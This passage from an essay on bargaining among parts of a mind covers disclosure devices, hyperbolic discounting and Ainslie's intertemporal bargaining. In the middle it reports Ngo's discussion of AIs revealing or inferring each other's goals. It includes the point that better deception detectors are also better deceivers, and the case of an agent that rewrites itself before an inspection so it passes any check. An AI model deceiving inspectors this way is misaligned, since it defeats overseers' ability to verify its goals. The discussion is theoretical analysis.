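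These kinds of refusal may benefit the part that refuses. Suppose each part could secure £2 by interrupting. The mechanism would then have to guarantee every type at least £2, and the shortfall would rise from £10 to £14. A part that can't leave but can make trouble may therefore be harder to bargain with than a neighbour who can only keep her car keys. The outcome depends on how much each part gains or loses by refusing, which Alonso and colleagues' model doesn't address.

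### Making types visible

Parts that could see each other's types would not need incentives to be honest. Sometimes being able to prove their types is enough. If Ben could prove that the car was worth little to him, he would do so to get a lower price. Ann would then assume that he valued the car more highly if he stayed silent, so even if his value were slightly higher, he would want to prove it. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the highest type had no reason to speak.

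Unravelling can fail if proof takes a lot of effort or resources, if others don't know whether a party can prove anything, or if the proof reveals too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a country refuses inspections because they would reveal too much. The paper's conditional disclosure devices avoid this problem. They reveal types and carry out an agreed plan only when both parties have committed to matching devices, and they punish any party that has not.

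Each device conditions on the other's commitment rather than on what the other has already revealed, so neither has to wait for the other to go first. A party can withhold its type but can't misreport it. The only way to depart from the plan is to choose a different device, and the punishment makes that unprofitable. The plan therefore doesn't have to be incentive compatible.

In the car example, the devices could set the midpoint price and punish by refusing to trade. The pair would then get the full average gain of £10 in a single meeting, without patience or a subsidy.

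DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an upper limit on cooperation and say current systems lack the necessary abilities. In a brain, the sparse connections that make information private would also make it hard for one part to inspect another. Artificial parts can have private information too. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that each language model in a team works from text that its supervisor may never see.

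One of Ngo's readers mentioned a proposal in which an AI hands over its resources to a successor that both parties have watched being built. Ngo objected that this works only if the AI's goals are written down explicitly, not spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret. Other readers suggested that an AI could infer another's goals from its history, or that two AIs could reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions, much as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices do. Ngo doubted that AIs could reliably infer each other's goals, because agents that get better at detecting deception also get better at deceiving.

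He also pointed out that an agent might change itself before the inspection. It could claim it gets very angry without cake, then turn itself into an agent that really does. It would pass any check and get more cake. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that chance, not the parties, determines the types.

### Parts that discount the future differently

Even with complete openness, a problem would remain if some parts were more patient than others. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give the example of Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They share everything they consume and choose whatever gives them the highest total utility.

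If two subagents with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10 today. If both options are a day later, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 and decide to wait for the 15. But the next day they face the original choice and take the 10, so the pair is inconsistent over time even though each subagent is consistent.

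The reason is that Constantine hardly cares what happens in the distant future, so Patience's preferences dominate any comparison between distant dates. With many parts, this can produce a well-known pattern. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is

∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t).

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones.

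Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group discount at different rates, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent over time or follow one member's preferences alone. This holds even if the collective function isn't a sum of the members' utilities. Their paper *Collective Time Preferences* applies the result to a single decision-maker made up of several "personalities".

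Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem assumes that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. If the members' weights can change with time, the group can be consistent without a dictator. Member i's weight after τ periods must be proportional to

(i's starting weight) × (i's discount factor)^τ.

The table applies this rule to Constantine and Patience, with equal weights at the start.

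| Day | Joint discount factor from this day to the next, as planned at the start | Constantine's weight on this day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1% |

The pair waits for the 15 whenever the joint discount factor is above 10/15, or about 0.67. With the new weights, they still want to wait when day 1 comes, so they keep to their plan. But after ten days Constantine has almost no say. His influence shrinks only because time passes, regardless of what he reports.

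Constantine might not accept this. At the start he cares little about having no influence on day 10, but when that day comes he cares about it a great deal. If he can block decisions then, the pair will have to renegotiate, and the inconsistency returns. Millner and Heal describe twin sisters whose problem is easier to solve, because a planner can divide an inheritance between them and let each spend her half at her own pace. Parts of a mind that share one body can't divide everything this way.

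Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose for others with different discount factors. About three quarters of them showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. The experiments measured how people decide for a group, so they show that the problem arises in practice, but not that one person's impatience comes from a group of inner parts.

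### Bargaining among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from the same hyperbolic curve but divides the mind differently. In his theory, the parties are the same person at successive times, and they disagree because a reward looks disproportionately attractive when it is close in time.

Suppose a person values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1 + D). They can have 10 today or 30 in three days. The larger reward is worth 30/4 = 7.5 to them today, so they take the 10. Ten days earlier, they would have preferred to wait for the 30, because it was then worth 30/14 ≈ 2.1 and the 10 was worth 10/11 ≈ 0.9.

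A later self can't reward or punish an earlier one, so the selves can't trade favours as two firms can. Ainslie explains self-control by proposing that people treat each choice as a test case. Someone who gives in today learns that they will probably give in next time too. According to *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, large future benefits then depend on today's choice, which gives people willpower without any separate faculty for it.

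The table shows what happens in the example if the person faces the same choice every week and expects today's choice to settle all the later ones.

| Weekly choices at stake | Present value of always taking 10 | Present value of always waiting for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

With four or more choices at stake, today's self prefers to wait, but this depends on the shape of the discount curve. With a constant discount factor, each additional week of delay would reduce the value of both options by the same proportion, so grouping the choices would not change which option today's self prefers.

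The arrangement needs memory and an interest in the future, but no currency or outside enforcement. It works like a reputation with oneself, and it is rigid because a single lapse can destroy it. A drink at a wedding might be worth more than the rule against drinking, but a person who allows honest exceptions also invites false ones. A rule without exceptions avoids this because, like a cartel's fixed price, it applies regardless of how much anyone cares on a given day. Ainslie says in *A Selectionist View of the Ego* that people can be only partly consistent, and that the most effective way to achieve this has compulsive side effects.

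Experiments support the claim that grouping choices makes people more patient. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on this, three with positive results. In two, participants chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several occasions. Some chose freely each time, some chose freely but were told that their first choice would probably predict the later ones, and some had to make one choice for the whole series. The last group was the most patient, followed by the second and then the first.

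The compulsory version doesn't test for bargaining between selves, because later selves have no choice to make. It shows only that people value a series differently from a single reward. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* reports that animals also become more farsighted when one choice settles several outcomes. The suggestion is a closer test of Ainslie's theory, since participants could still change their minds later. In one experiment, the suggestion made cigarette smokers significantly more patient. But the smokers might also have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters considered sensible.

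*Framing as a mechanism* explains why direct evidence is scarce. In Ainslie's theory, people's expectations of themselves and their preferences affect each other, so experimenters can't easily vary one without the other. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) considers the hyperbolic curves well established but acknowledges that people experience themselves as basically unitary. He also finds it surprising that so few people have noticed themselves grouping their choices, if that is how they form intentions.
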